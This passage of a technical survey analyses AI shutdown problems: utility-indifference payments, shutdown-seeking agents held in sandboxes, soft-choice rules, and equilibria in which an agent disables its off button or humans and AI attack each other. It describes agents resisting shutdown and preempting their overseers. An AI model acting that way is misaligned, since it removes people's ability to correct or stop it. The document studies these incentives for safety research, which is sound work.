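A fixed payment can also stop working when the agent's rewards change. If the agent's reward doubles to 2 per period, disabling the button is worth 18, while waiting with the old payment of 10 is worth 15.26, so the agent resists again. Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on the agent's earlier action. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the payment at the moment the agent switches from one reward function to another. The agent receives the best value it could have achieved under the old function minus the value it now expects under the new one. They prove that it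 pursues the old reward optimally until the switch and the new one optimally afterwards. However, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the payment mechanism, so they suggest a slightly unequal payment to give it a reason to keep the mechanism.

### What indifference leaves open

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to prepare for it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button takes a little extra work. The agent will not do this work, however dangerous the machines would be after a press, because the compensating reward makes up for whatever goes wrong in that case.

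Another problem arises if the agent can influence when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads, worth 10, is then the only outcome without a press, and the reward after a press is set to match it. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, even though it doesn't affect the coin. Armstrong had recommended tying the method to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. The probability of a press isn't constant when an operator presses because something has gone wrong.

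The state at which the compensating reward is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a version based on what the agent would expect once it has reached the state with the button. The agent may still avoid that state. For example, if the only supervised corridor in the warehouse is also the slow one, a reward that matches the value of continuing down that corridor gives the agent no reason to enter it.

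In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which indifference does ensure that the agent obeys. The agent must keep the human vigilant and able to shut down both it and any agents it has created. It must also consider every possible human instruction, and caution must have no downside for it. The building-site example casts doubt on much of what these conditions assume. The payment removes one incentive, but the designer still has to secure the rest of the required behaviour by other means.

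### Agents built to seek shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately giving an AI a large reward for shutdown, by making shutdown its only final goal. Its developers would then make shutdown hard to reach. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in return for useful work. The AI would do the work as long as it could not hack the safe. If it learned to, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

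One objection, which follows from the table above, is that such an AI may behave badly to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a fault in the obstacles, which designers can correct after the AI has safely shut down. One correction is a slow shutdown, in which misbehaviour leaves the AI running for a while with too little computing power to do much. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 on shutdown and nothing before then, with γ = 0.9. Shutdown after a five-period task is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If misbehaviour brings shutdown after one period, it is worth 0.9, and the AI misbehaves. If misbehaviour brings shutdown only after ten periods, it is worth 0.35, and the AI does the task. But the operator would probably rather stop a misbehaving system at once, so the slow shutdown works only if she commits to it.

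Goldstein and Robinson also think a shutdown goal would be easier to train than the exact balance indifference requires. They accept that the AI might resist attempts to remove the goal.

Conitzer adds a secondary goal, which the AI pursues if it cannot shut itself down. He places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what it can reach, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out. One concern is that the AI would spend all its time trying to escape. Conitzer answers that designers should be able to arrange the obstacles so that the AI's best policy is clearly to give up after a short while. Another concern is that people might come to depend on an AI that one day finds the button. He suggests using puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

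Conitzer also lists the assumptions a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI with abilities between these two sets before building anything stronger, and that AI must press the button immediately. They must then stop building stronger systems. He doubts they would stop, because they could strengthen the inner sandbox a little and switch the AI back on.

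## Softmax and power-law choice rules

So far, the agent in the button game has always taken the better action, even when the advantage was tiny. It always disables the button if the penalty for doing so is 4.73 and never does if the penalty is 4.75. Softmax and power-law rules replace this jump with probabilities that change gradually, so an agent usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one. Analysts use these rules to model both agents and the humans who supervise them.

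### The two rules

Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum covers all the actions available in state s. The rationality parameter β is zero or more. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the probability of the best action goes to 1. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally.

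Under softmax, the log-odds of resisting shutdown rather than allowing it are β times the difference between the two actions' Q-values, which is the one-step incentive. Using the whole-policy gap instead (2.74 rather than 0.52 in the button game) would overstate how reliably the agent resists at the current step.

The power-law rule uses powers of the Q-values:

π(a | s) = Q(s, a)^β / Σ_b Q(s, b)^β

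The power-law rule has the same limits as softmax, but its odds depend on the ratio of the two values rather than their difference. Because Q^β = exp(β log Q), the power law is a softmax over the logarithms of the values.

This form works only with positive values. If all the values are negative, the rule becomes π(a | s) ∝ (−Q(s, a))^(−β), which is a softmax over −log(−Q). For example, with Q-values of −2 and −4 and β = 5, the weights are 2⁻⁵ and 4⁻⁵, so the better action is 32 times as likely as the worse one and has a probability of 0.97.

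The power law doesn't give choice probabilities when one value is positive and another is negative. In the button game, this happens once the penalty for disabling the button exceeds 10. A value of exactly 0 is also a problem, because an action with that value has zero probability at any β above 0 when the other values are positive, and infinite weight when they are negative.

Softmax comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work showed that the probability of finding a system in a particular state falls exponentially as the energy of that state rises. β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a "hot" agent acts more randomly. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived rules of this general kind by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This implies that each option has a weight and that people choose in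 proportion to the weights. The softmax formula now also describes players in a quantal response equilibrium, fallible humans in the off-switch game and the choice of the next word in a language model.

Luce's assumption creates a problem for shutdown models because the probability of disabling the button depends on how many ways of disabling it the analyst lists as separate actions. Suppose disabling the button is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5.26. At β = 1, a softmax agent disables the button with probability 0.22. If the analyst lists ten equally good ways to disable it, and the values stay the same, the probability rises to 0.74. The power law has the same problem, but a best-response agent would wait in either case.

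### Scale and zero point

With the button game's values of 8 for disabling the button now and 7.48 for waiting one period, the two rules give very different probabilities of disabling it at β = 5:

| | Softmax | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Original values, 8 and 7.48 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| All rewards and costs times ten, 80 and 74.8 | over 0.999 | 0.58 |
| 100 added to both values, 108 and 107.48 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

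Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between values, so adding a constant to every value doesn't change them. Power-law probabilities stay the same when every value is multiplied by a positive constant, because they depend only on ratios. With two actions, a rule with both properties could depend only on which value is larger, so it couldn't respond gradually to changes in the values.

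A softmax β therefore has no meaning without the reward scale. An agent with β = 5 whose rewards are in crates behaves exactly like an agent with β = 60 whose rewards are in dozens of crates. A β of 10 is little evidence that an agent is "nearly rational" unless the reader also knows how large the differences between its Q-values are. The power-law rule doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but it does depend on the zero point. The extra 100 in the table comes from adding 10 to the reward in every period, including the periods when the agent is off. This leaves the best option unchanged but makes a power-law agent choose almost at random.

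The same caution applies to a β estimated from behaviour. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) infers an opponent's β during play by finding the value that makes the observed actions most likely. In the button game, an agent that disables the button 93% of the time when the gap is 0.52 has a β of about 5. But the data determine only the product of β and the gap, so the estimate of β can be no more accurate than the reward function the analyst assumes.

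Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue for the power law on the basis of scale invariance. Their robot's reward is negative and approaches zero as people become able to reach more of their possible goals. They think the robot's policy should not change if added uncertainty in its model multiplies everyone's chance of reaching every goal by the same factor. Always choosing the best action meets this requirement, and so does the power law, provided that the reward is also built from power functions.

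With the constants from the paper's experiment, halving every chance multiplies the robot's values by about 4.6, so values of −2 and −4 become about −9.2 and −18.4. At β = 5, the power law gives the better action a probability of 0.97 both before and after the change. A softmax with β = 0.5 would raise that probability from 0.73 to 0.99, making the robot more decisive only because everyone's prospects had worsened.

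The argument works for this robot because its scale has a meaningful zero. Ordinary reward functions usually don't have one, so softmax fits them better, as long as the analyst reports the unit.

The two rules also respond differently to delay. Suppose the agent must choose now between two programs worth 8 and 7.48 that take effect only after ten periods, with no rewards before then. Discounting at γ = 0.9 multiplies both values by 0.35. A softmax agent with β = 5 then picks the better program with probability 0.71 instead of 0.93, so it chooses less carefully when consequences are distant. The power-law probability stays at 0.58. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use this property to discourage the robot from disempowering people in the far future. They apply a softmax to values on a logarithmic scale, where a delay subtracts the same amount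 from every value. This is equivalent to a power law on the original scale.

### Putting the rule back into the Bellman equation

The value of 7.48 for waiting assumes that the agent will disable the button tomorrow for certain. A softmax agent won't. To be consistent, its values must allow for its own later mistakes:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a), with π the softmax of the same Q-values

This is a soft Bellman equation. The probabilities and values depend on each other, so the analyst has to solve for them together. In the button game, let x be the probability of disabling the button in one period. Disabling is worth 8, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.81V, where V = 8x + (1 − x)(1 + 0.81V).

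At β = 1, the solution is x = 0.67. Waiting is worth 7.29 instead of 7.48 because the agent may also fail to disable the button tomorrow. If waiting were worth 7.48, x would be only 0.63.

An agent that waits will choose again in the next period unless the human has pressed the button. The chance that it disables the button before she presses it is

x / (x + (1 − x)p)

which is 0.95 at x = 0.67 and p = 0.1. The table adds a version of the game in which disabling the button costs 6, so that the agent does better by leaving it alone.

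| β | Cost 2: per period | Cost 2: eventually | Cost 6: per period | Cost 6: eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

At a cost of 6, the whole-policy incentive is −1.26, but at β = 1 the agent still has an 86% chance of eventually disabling the button. The chance is this high because the agent chooses again each period until it disables the button. At β = 3, its chance of disabling the button in any one period is below 4%, which would look harmless in a short test, but its chance of eventually doing so is 27%.

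These small probabilities matter more when the human presses the button less often. With p = 0.1, the agent is more likely than not to disable the button if x is above 1/11. With p = 0.01, an x of 1% is enough. An analyst who uses a soft rule should therefore report the eventual probability of resistance along with the probability per period.

### When the equation has several solutions

Unlike the Bellman equation for fixed policies, the soft version can have more than one solution. Heitzig and Potham show this with a single human and two states. In state s, she can stay and receive 1, or leave and receive 0. If she leaves, she receives 0 forever. Let p be the probability that she stays and γ = 0.99. Staying is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99p) and leaving is worth 0, so the softmax rule requires

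p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β / (1 − 0.99p)))

If she expects to leave soon by mistake, staying today is worth little more than leaving, so she makes little effort to stay and her expectation is correct. If she expects to stay for a long time, staying is worth up to 100, so she almost never leaves and her expectation is again correct. Heitzig and Potham call these the pessimistic and optimistic assessments.

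At β = 0.2, the equation has three solutions: p = 0.63, p = 0.93 and a p so close to 1 that the human leaves about twice in a billion periods. Heitzig and Potham report three solutions for β between about 0.20 and 0.78, but solving their equation directly gives a range of about 0.074 to 0.289. They also state that a power-law human behaves the same way, but she cannot in this example, because leaving is worth exactly 0 and a power-law human therefore never leaves.

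The button game has the same equation if γ = 0.99, the human never presses the button and disabling it costs 100. Disabling the button then achieves nothing and has a value of 0. At β = 0.2, the agent's probability of disabling it in each period can be 0.37, 0.07 or practically zero, and the model doesn't determine which. Repeatedly updating the values leads to 0.37 if they start at 0, and to the solution near zero if they start at those of a perfectly rational agent. Ending the game after a very large but finite number of periods also leads to 0.37, because backward induction starts from a final value of 0.

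One could try to select a single solution by starting at β = 0, where only one exists, and slowly raising β. In the two-state example, this follows the pessimistic solution up to p = 0.79 at β = 0.289, where it vanishes and only the solution with p near 1 remains. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the method may not always work, and they leave open whether raising γ from 0 would do better. Raising γ can fail in the same way, since at β = 0.3 the solution that starts at γ = 0 vanishes when γ reaches about 0.98.

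Feedback of this kind also produces several solutions outside sequential problems. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) analyses a population choosing between two options, each of which has a higher payoff when it is more popular. Up to β = 2, an even split is the only solution. Above 2, a majority for either option can sustain itself, and at β = 3 that majority is about 93%. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) considers a softmax choice whose value rises linearly with its own probability, and proves that there is only one solution if β times the slope is at most 4. The paper also shows that a system settles more slowly as it approaches the point where its solution vanishes. A sudden large increase in the number of rounds a computation needs is therefore a reason to check for other solutions.

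None of this arises in a game that never returns to an earlier state. Heitzig and Potham point out that backward induction gives a single set of soft values in such a game.

### Soft Q-learning

A different definition of value restores uniqueness in games with cycles. In soft Q-learning, the agent has a reference policy ρ, usually one that picks every action equally often, and pays a cost for departing from it. The cost in each period is (1/β) × log(π(a | s)/ρ(a | s)). The best policy under this cost gives each action a probability proportional to ρ(a | s) exp(β Q(s, a)), which is the softmax rule when ρ is uniform. The value of a state becomes

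V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(β Q(s, a))

As β goes to infinity, this approaches the largest Q-value, and as β goes to 0, it approaches the average under ρ. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that each round of updating multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so there is only one solution. Their proof assumes that the two players each have their own β and share one reward function, whose value the second player may try to raise or lower, so it doesn't cover an agent and a human with unrelated rewards.

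*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes the same formula with a uniform ρ, called "mellowmax", to replace the plain softmax average. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the two and notes that the plain average lacks a unique solution in general, although learning algorithms may still converge. Notation may differ between such papers. The 2018 paper divides by β in the exponent, so a larger β makes its agent more random.

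In the button game at β = 1, soft Q-learning gives a probability of 0.68 for disabling the button, close to the earlier 0.67. In the two-state example at β = 0.2, it has a single solution, 0.61. The optimistic solution disappears because staying for certain would lower the objective by log(2)/0.2, or about 3.5, per period to earn a reward of only 1.

So the value no longer measures reward alone, and this can distort a self-preservation incentive. Many algorithms leave out ρ and give the agent a bonus for randomness, an approach called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In a state with n equally good actions, the bonus is log(n)/β per period. When the agent is off, it has no choices and gets no bonus. If a running agent has ten interchangeable ways of doing its job, then at β = 1 it receives an extra 2.3 in every period it runs. The highest cost at which disabling the button beats never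 disabling it rises from 4.74 to about 15.6. This is the zero-point problem again, because only the running states receive the constant bonus. A uniform ρ over the ten actions removes it.

### Mistakes and a second β

Under softmax with a finite β, an agent has some chance of taking any available action, including disastrous ones. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands people the ones they can read. Some of the other switches destroy the world. The robot knows this, but because its β is finite, it still has some chance of flipping one. If later boxes hold a larger share of these switches, the robot eventually does better to leave the next box closed. A smaller β makes that point come earlier, but also makes the robot more likely to open the box anyway "by mistake".

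The experiment in the same paper uses a power law with β = 5. If a harmful action has a value of −4 and the alternative −2, the robot takes the harmful action about once in 33 decisions, and will more likely than not take it at least once in 23 decisions. If the harmful action is 100 times as bad as the alternative, the chance is about one in ten billion per decision. How safe a given β is therefore depends on how low the values of harmful actions are relative to those of the alternatives.

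Heitzig and Potham suggest using two parameters. The robot would compute its values with a small β, so that they give enough weight to its own later mistakes, and then choose its actions with a larger β, so that it makes fewer mistakes. This should keep it away from the boxes.

In the button game, the same change is less welcome because it makes the agent disable the button more often. Suppose disabling the button carries a penalty of 6. An agent that uses β = 5 both to compute values and to act disables it in 0.2% of periods, while one that computes values with β = 1 and acts with β = 5 disables it in about 8%. Expecting mistakes lowers the value of waiting, because the agent must keep choosing correctly while the button is live. It doesn't lower the value of disabling, which leaves no further choices to get wrong. Waiting remains the better action, since mixing two equally good actions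 loses no value, but its advantage shrinks from 1.26 to 0.48. Whether expecting mistakes makes an agent more cautious depends on which action leaves more opportunities for them.

### Are the reasons for soft choice good ones?

Analysts often justify softmax as a model of human error. It realistically makes mistakes less likely the more value they lose. But with two options, it never gives the worse one more than half the probability, while people sometimes consistently prefer the worse option. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) instead models humans with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size and people overweight small probabilities.

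Suppose an operator loses 1 for certain by pressing the button. If she lets the agent run, there is a 5% chance that she loses 15, which is an expected loss of 0.75. A softmax human therefore presses less than half the time at any β. With the typical parameters that Waldner and colleagues list, she treats the 5% as about 11%. The risk then feels like a loss of 2.7 and pressing like a loss of 2.25, so she presses. Waldner and colleagues don't claim to predict real behaviour, but the example shows that adjusting β cannot represent every kind of human error. Heitzig and Potham add some flexibility by letting the human follow habit part of the time and softmax the rest. They also let β differ between states, which gives their robot a reason to prefer situations in which people decide well.

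Exploration is a better reason for random choice while an agent is still learning, because a random action can reveal an error in the agent's model of the world. Heitzig and Potham accordingly raise β during training. But the agent in the button game already knows all the probabilities and rewards, so it learns nothing by disabling the button, and it cannot undo the action. A model that represents exploration needs to include something the agent does not yet know.

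The remaining reason is that soft choice may limit over-optimisation, in which an agent pushes a flawed measure to an extreme that its designers did not want. Suppose nine ordinary actions score 8 and one action that exploits a flaw scores 9. A softmax agent takes the exploit 94% of the time at β = 5, but only 23% of the time at β = 1. The lower β helps here because the ordinary actions are numerous and score almost as well. If the exploit scored 20, the agent would take it almost every time even at β = 1.

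A low β also makes the agent more likely to do things that the measure correctly rates as harmful. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of β as a trade-off between these two dangers. In the example with β = 1, suppose an eleventh action causes serious damage. Its score must be about −1 or lower, compared with 8 for the ordinary actions, to keep the chance that the agent takes it at least once in 1,000 decisions below 1%. If the measure leaves out most of the damage and gives the action a 7, the agent takes it in about 3% of decisions.

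## Solving for both players at once

Until now, the human has pressed the button with a fixed probability, whatever the agent did. Now suppose she chooses when to press. She gets 1 for each period the agent runs with the button enabled. If the agent disables the button, she loses 5 in that period and gets nothing afterwards. She also gets nothing after a shutdown. The agent still loses 2 by disabling the button, and both players discount at γ = 0.9. As before, the agent moves first in each period. If it waits, the human then decides whether to press.

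### Three equilibria in the button game

Let x be the probability that the agent disables a live button in any period, and p the probability that she presses the button if the agent waits. Neither player has a choice once the button is disabled or the agent is off, so we only need to check the two decisions in the live state.

The agent's best reply is the same as when p was fixed. It disables the button at once if p is above 1/36 (about 0.028), waits if p is lower, and is indifferent if p is exactly 1/36.

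For the human, let W be the value of starting a period with a live button:

W = −5x + (1 − x)(1 + 0.9(1 − p)W), so W = (1 − 6x) / (1 − 0.9(1 − x)(1 − p))

Once the agent has waited, pressing gives her 0 from the next period on, and not pressing gives her 0.9W. She therefore presses if W is negative. The denominator is always positive, so this happens when x is above 1/6. Only three pairs of policies satisfy both players:

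| Equilibrium | Agent disables | Human presses | Agent's value | Human's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Never | Never | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | With probability 1/6 | With probability 1/36 | 8 | 0 |
| Preemption | At once | At once, if she gets the chance | 8 | −5 |

In peace, the agent would get 8 instead of 10 by disabling the button. On the human's turn, she would get 0 instead of 9 by pressing it.

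In preemption, the agent expects the human to press the button at the first opportunity. Waiting is therefore worth only 1 to the agent, so it disables the button immediately and she never gets a turn. If the agent waited by mistake, she would expect it to disable the button in the next period, which is worth −4.5 to her, so she would press.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between their options, and each one's probability comes from the other's payoffs. If the human stood to lose 99 instead of 5, she would press the button just as often, but the agent would disable it with probability 1/100 instead of 1/6. With the original numbers, the agent disables the button before she presses it in 88% of cases.

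### Which plans are credible

If the agent disables the button at once, the human never has to carry out her plan. Any plan to press with a probability above 1/36 is enough to make the agent do this, so any such plan gives a Nash equilibrium. Most of these plans are empty threats. Against an agent that is about to disable the button, pressing with probability 0.5, for example, is worse for the human than pressing for certain. Only the plan to press for certain therefore gives a Markov perfect equilibrium.

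If the agent always waits, her threat to press the button would not be credible either, because pressing it would lose her 9. For the same reason, she can credibly promise never to press it. Nobody needs to remove the button, because she wants the agent to keep running.

In the game with the locked door, the power cut came after the tampering, so a credible threat to cut the power would have kept the door open. In the button game, she can press the button only before the agent tampers, so a credible threat to press it makes the agent tamper sooner.

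### The incentive depends on what the agent expects

The whole-policy incentive to disable the button is 8 − 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). The agent's rewards are the same in every column:

| Press probability the agent expects | 0 | 1/36 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to disable | −2 | 0 | 2.74 | 7 |

An analyst who knows the agent's reward function perfectly still can't tell whether it will resist. She also needs to know what the agent expects the human to do, which depends on what the human expects the agent to do. Both peace and preemption are equilibria if disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by an amount c between 0 and 9. If c is above 9, the agent would rather be switched off in the next period than disable the button, so only peace is an equilibrium. If c is negative, disabling the button increases the agent's reward even when the human never presses it, so only preemption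 is an equilibrium.

### Saklakov's equilibrium theorem

Saklakov draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. His human either trusts the AI or preempts it by shutting it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. He gives the payoffs mostly in words, with the human's first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts | High, high | Very low, value of a takeover |
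| Human preempts | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

His theorem concerns Δ, the AI's whole-policy incentive to take control. A stable peaceful equilibrium can exist when Δ is negative, but not when it is zero or more. The proof, which he labels informal, starts by assuming that the human trusts the AI. When Δ is zero or more, the AI loses nothing by fighting, so it fights. The human foresees this and preempts, and the AI foresees that and fights as well. When Δ is negative, the AI's best reply to trust is to cooperate, and the human has no reason to give up the AI's services.

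The difficulty is that Δ depends on p, which Saklakov holds fixed while the human chooses between trusting and preempting. But he defines trust as letting the AI operate without intervening. If she does that in every period, p is 0, and his own formula gives

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ) = −C − r

This is negative for any positive reward r and any cost C of zero or more, however patient the AI is. So cooperating is the best reply to lasting trust, and peace is an equilibrium. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 1, Saklakov calculates that Δ is about 47.8 and classes confrontation as likely. The same AI has a Δ of −2 if it faces a human who never shuts it down. His proof doesn't account for how expecting trust lowers Δ.

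The theorem can be defended if even a trusting human leaves some risk of shutdown, for example because another official might overrule her or a false alarm might go off. Potapov, who accepts Saklakov's criterion, adds that humans may be unable to commit to cooperation if they later feel more threatened. If p cannot fall below some background level, the AI compares fighting and cooperating at that level, and the first half of the proof works whenever Δ is positive there. The theorem then means that peace requires a low enough background risk. For the patient AI with C = 1, the risk must be below about 0.0002 per period, or one shutdown in roughly 4,850 periods. Conflict is therefore not inevitable, as Saklakov claims, but this condition is demanding enough that his worry about patient agents and takeovers that lose the AI little still holds.

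When Δ is exactly 0, the AI is indifferent between cooperating and attacking. Cooperating is therefore still a best reply to trust, and trust with cooperation is a Nash equilibrium by the usual definition. Saklakov excludes it by assuming that an indifferent AI might attack and that the human won't take the chance. That caution is reasonable advice for the human, but Nash equilibrium doesn't require it.

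### Strategies that depend on the past

All three equilibria of the button game use policies that depend only on the current state. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that, in general, a player's action can depend on the whole history of states and actions. If players may use such strategies, the three equilibria remain equilibria, but there are also others.

While the button is live, histories differ only in how many quiet periods have passed, but this is enough to create new equilibria. For example, both players can leave the button alone for 20 periods and then switch to the mixed equilibrium. In the last quiet period, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 to the agent, more than the 8 it would get by not waiting, and the human is indifferent about pressing. In earlier periods, both strictly prefer to leave the button alone. An observer who concluded from the 20 quiet periods that the agent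 had no incentive to resist would be wrong about period 21.

However, peace cannot hold if both players know when it will end. Suppose they know that the agent will disable the button in period 50. The human would press it in period 49 if she got the chance, so the agent disables it in period 49 instead. She would then press it in period 48, and so on back to the first period. This happens, for instance, if both players know that disabling the button will become profitable in itself in period 50. The agent then disables it in the first period, taking an immediate loss of 2, because of a change in incentives 49 periods away.

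### Choosing among equilibria

An analyst who finds several equilibria can report them all, but a forecast requires a reason to expect one over the others. In the button game, common criteria for choosing among equilibria favor different ones.

Both players do better in peace than in preemption, so they would choose peace if they could talk and trust each other's word. But the agent stops waiting if it thinks the chance of a press is above 2.8% per period, and the human presses if she thinks the chance of tampering is above 16.7%. Once they are in preemption, the agent would have to be more than 97.2% sure that the human won't press before it went back to waiting, and the human more than 83.3% sure that the agent won't tamper. Risk dominance, a criterion that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for simple games with two equilibria, favours the equilibrium that withstands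 more doubt about the other player, which here is preemption.

If the game has a last period, backward induction can lead to peace or preemption, depending on the assumed ending. In the last period, the agent has no future rewards to protect, so it has no reason to disable the button unless disabling is profitable in itself. If it isn't, the human has no reason to press in the period before, so the agent has no reason to disable the button then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the result is peace from the start, even if the game lasts a million periods. Now suppose disabling the button is profitable in itself in each of the last three periods. The human would then press just before they begin. Three more periods of running are worth 2.44 to the agent at that point, so it would rather lose 2 by disabling the button first. Backward induction then leads to preemption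 from the start.

Players might also reach an equilibrium through experience. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that people often fail to reach one by reasoning alone, even when the game has only one. In a well-known experiment, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but the average is typically around 30, and it approaches 0 only when the same people play repeatedly and see the results. Repetition also helps players settle on an equilibrium in games that have several.

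A shutdown game may not allow this kind of learning. Suppose the agent estimates from experience how likely the human is to press the button. If its initial estimate is 2%, it waits, sees no press, and lowers the estimate, which gives it more reason to keep waiting. If its initial estimate is 5%, it disables the button in the first period and never finds out whether the human would have pressed it.

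The human may be able to change the game so that fewer equilibria remain. Suppose she installs a lock that lets the button work in only one period in 40, at random, and the agent can see this. Even if she presses every period, the chance of shutdown is only 2.5% per period, so the agent prefers to wait whatever she intends. She then has no reason to press, and peace is the only equilibrium. A less reliable button makes her better off in this model because the only danger is that the agent disables it. If the agent could also develop a fault, the delay in shutting it down could be harmful.

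### Quantal response equilibrium

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium, an equilibrium for players who make mistakes, for one-shot games in 1995 and for games with successive moves in 1998. In this equilibrium, both players choose softly, for instance by the softmax rule, each with its own β. Each player's Q-values are its expected returns if both follow these policies in future, so they account for both players' mistakes. The human and the agent therefore each know how often the other errs. As both β values go to infinity, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

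Peace is harder to sustain in the button game when the players choose softly. If both players have β = 1, the only solution is close to preemption. The agent disables the button with probability 0.999, and the other player would press it with probability 0.989. A peaceful solution appears only when β is above about 2.1. Below that, even an agent that prefers to wait disables the button by mistake so often that the other player does better to press it. This gives the agent a reason to disable it on purpose.

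At β = 3, there is a peaceful solution in which the agent disables the button in about 0.3% of periods and she practically never presses it. Since she leaves the button alone, the agent will eventually disable it by mistake, ending the peace. This takes about 350 periods on average at β = 3 and about 22,000 at β = 5.

McKelvey and Palfrey also used their equilibrium to select among Nash equilibria, by starting at β = 0 and following the solution as β rises. In the button game, both players initially act at random, so the human presses the button half the time and the agent disables it half the time. Against this random play, the human does better to press and the agent does better to disable the button. As β rises, these preferences reinforce each other and lead to preemption. Backward induction selects the opposite outcome.

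### The cost of computing equilibria

When the human's policy is given, linear programming can find the agent's best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With two strategic players, the analyst has to find policies that are best responses to each other, which is much harder in general.

Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them, and most experts doubt that one exists. Jin and colleagues proved that finding state-based equilibria of discounted stochastic games is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it. Their hardness result also holds for approximate equilibria if the allowed error shrinks as the game grows.

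Letting players take turns helps if the game has a fixed end, because backward induction then finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Without a fixed end, Jin and colleagues found that turn-based games with many players are as hard to solve as the general case, even at a constant discount factor. These games become easy again if policies can depend on the time step and the discount factor isn't too close to 1. Jin and colleagues also found a fast method for turn-based games in which each player receives rewards, all of the same sign, in only one state that it controls. Shutdown games rarely meet this condition, since the agent's reward usually depends on what happens after the human's move.

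These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the game, so they don't prevent an analyst from solving a model with a handful of states. In larger models, an analyst can fix the human's policy, find the agent's best reply, then find the human's best reply to that, and repeat. Ivanov and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of their principal-agent game, and that the number of rounds it needs is at most one more than the number of periods in the game.

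In games without a fixed end, the result can depend on where the procedure starts. If the analyst starts the button game with p = 0.1, the agent disables the button. The human's best plan is then to press at once, and the procedure stops at preemption. Starting with p = 0.02 leads to peace. The analyst can't tell from either run that the other equilibrium exists, so they should try several starting points before concluding that conflict is inevitable or that the agent is safe.

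### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that conflict is the likely default under present law. Companies own their AI systems and can delete or retrain them at will, and the state would back them if a system resisted. The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners' goals. Such systems have some chance of winning a conflict but could also lose. Humans and AI each choose to attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently, or to ignore the other side and pursue their own goals. The human payoff comes first:

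| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By attacking, each side gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other attacks. Both sides therefore attack, although both would be better off in peace.

The button game has a peaceful equilibrium because the agent gains nothing from disabling the button except protection from shutdown. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a successful attacker also takes the resources the other side would have used. A similar gain would eliminate the peaceful equilibrium in the button game if it raised the agent's reward by more than about 0.22 in every later period, because the agent would then disable the button even if it were sure the button would never be pressed. Whether conflict is the default therefore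 depends largely on how much an AI could gain from control beyond its own safety. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs could produce an assurance game, where peace and conflict are both equilibria, or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest case to resolve.

Repetition can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If these payoffs were per period and both sides survived every attack, each could threaten to attack forever after a single betrayal, and peace would be an equilibrium for any γ of at least 0.5. But Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower the other side permanently, because a weaker strike would invite retaliation. If the attack succeeded, the victim could not carry out its threat.

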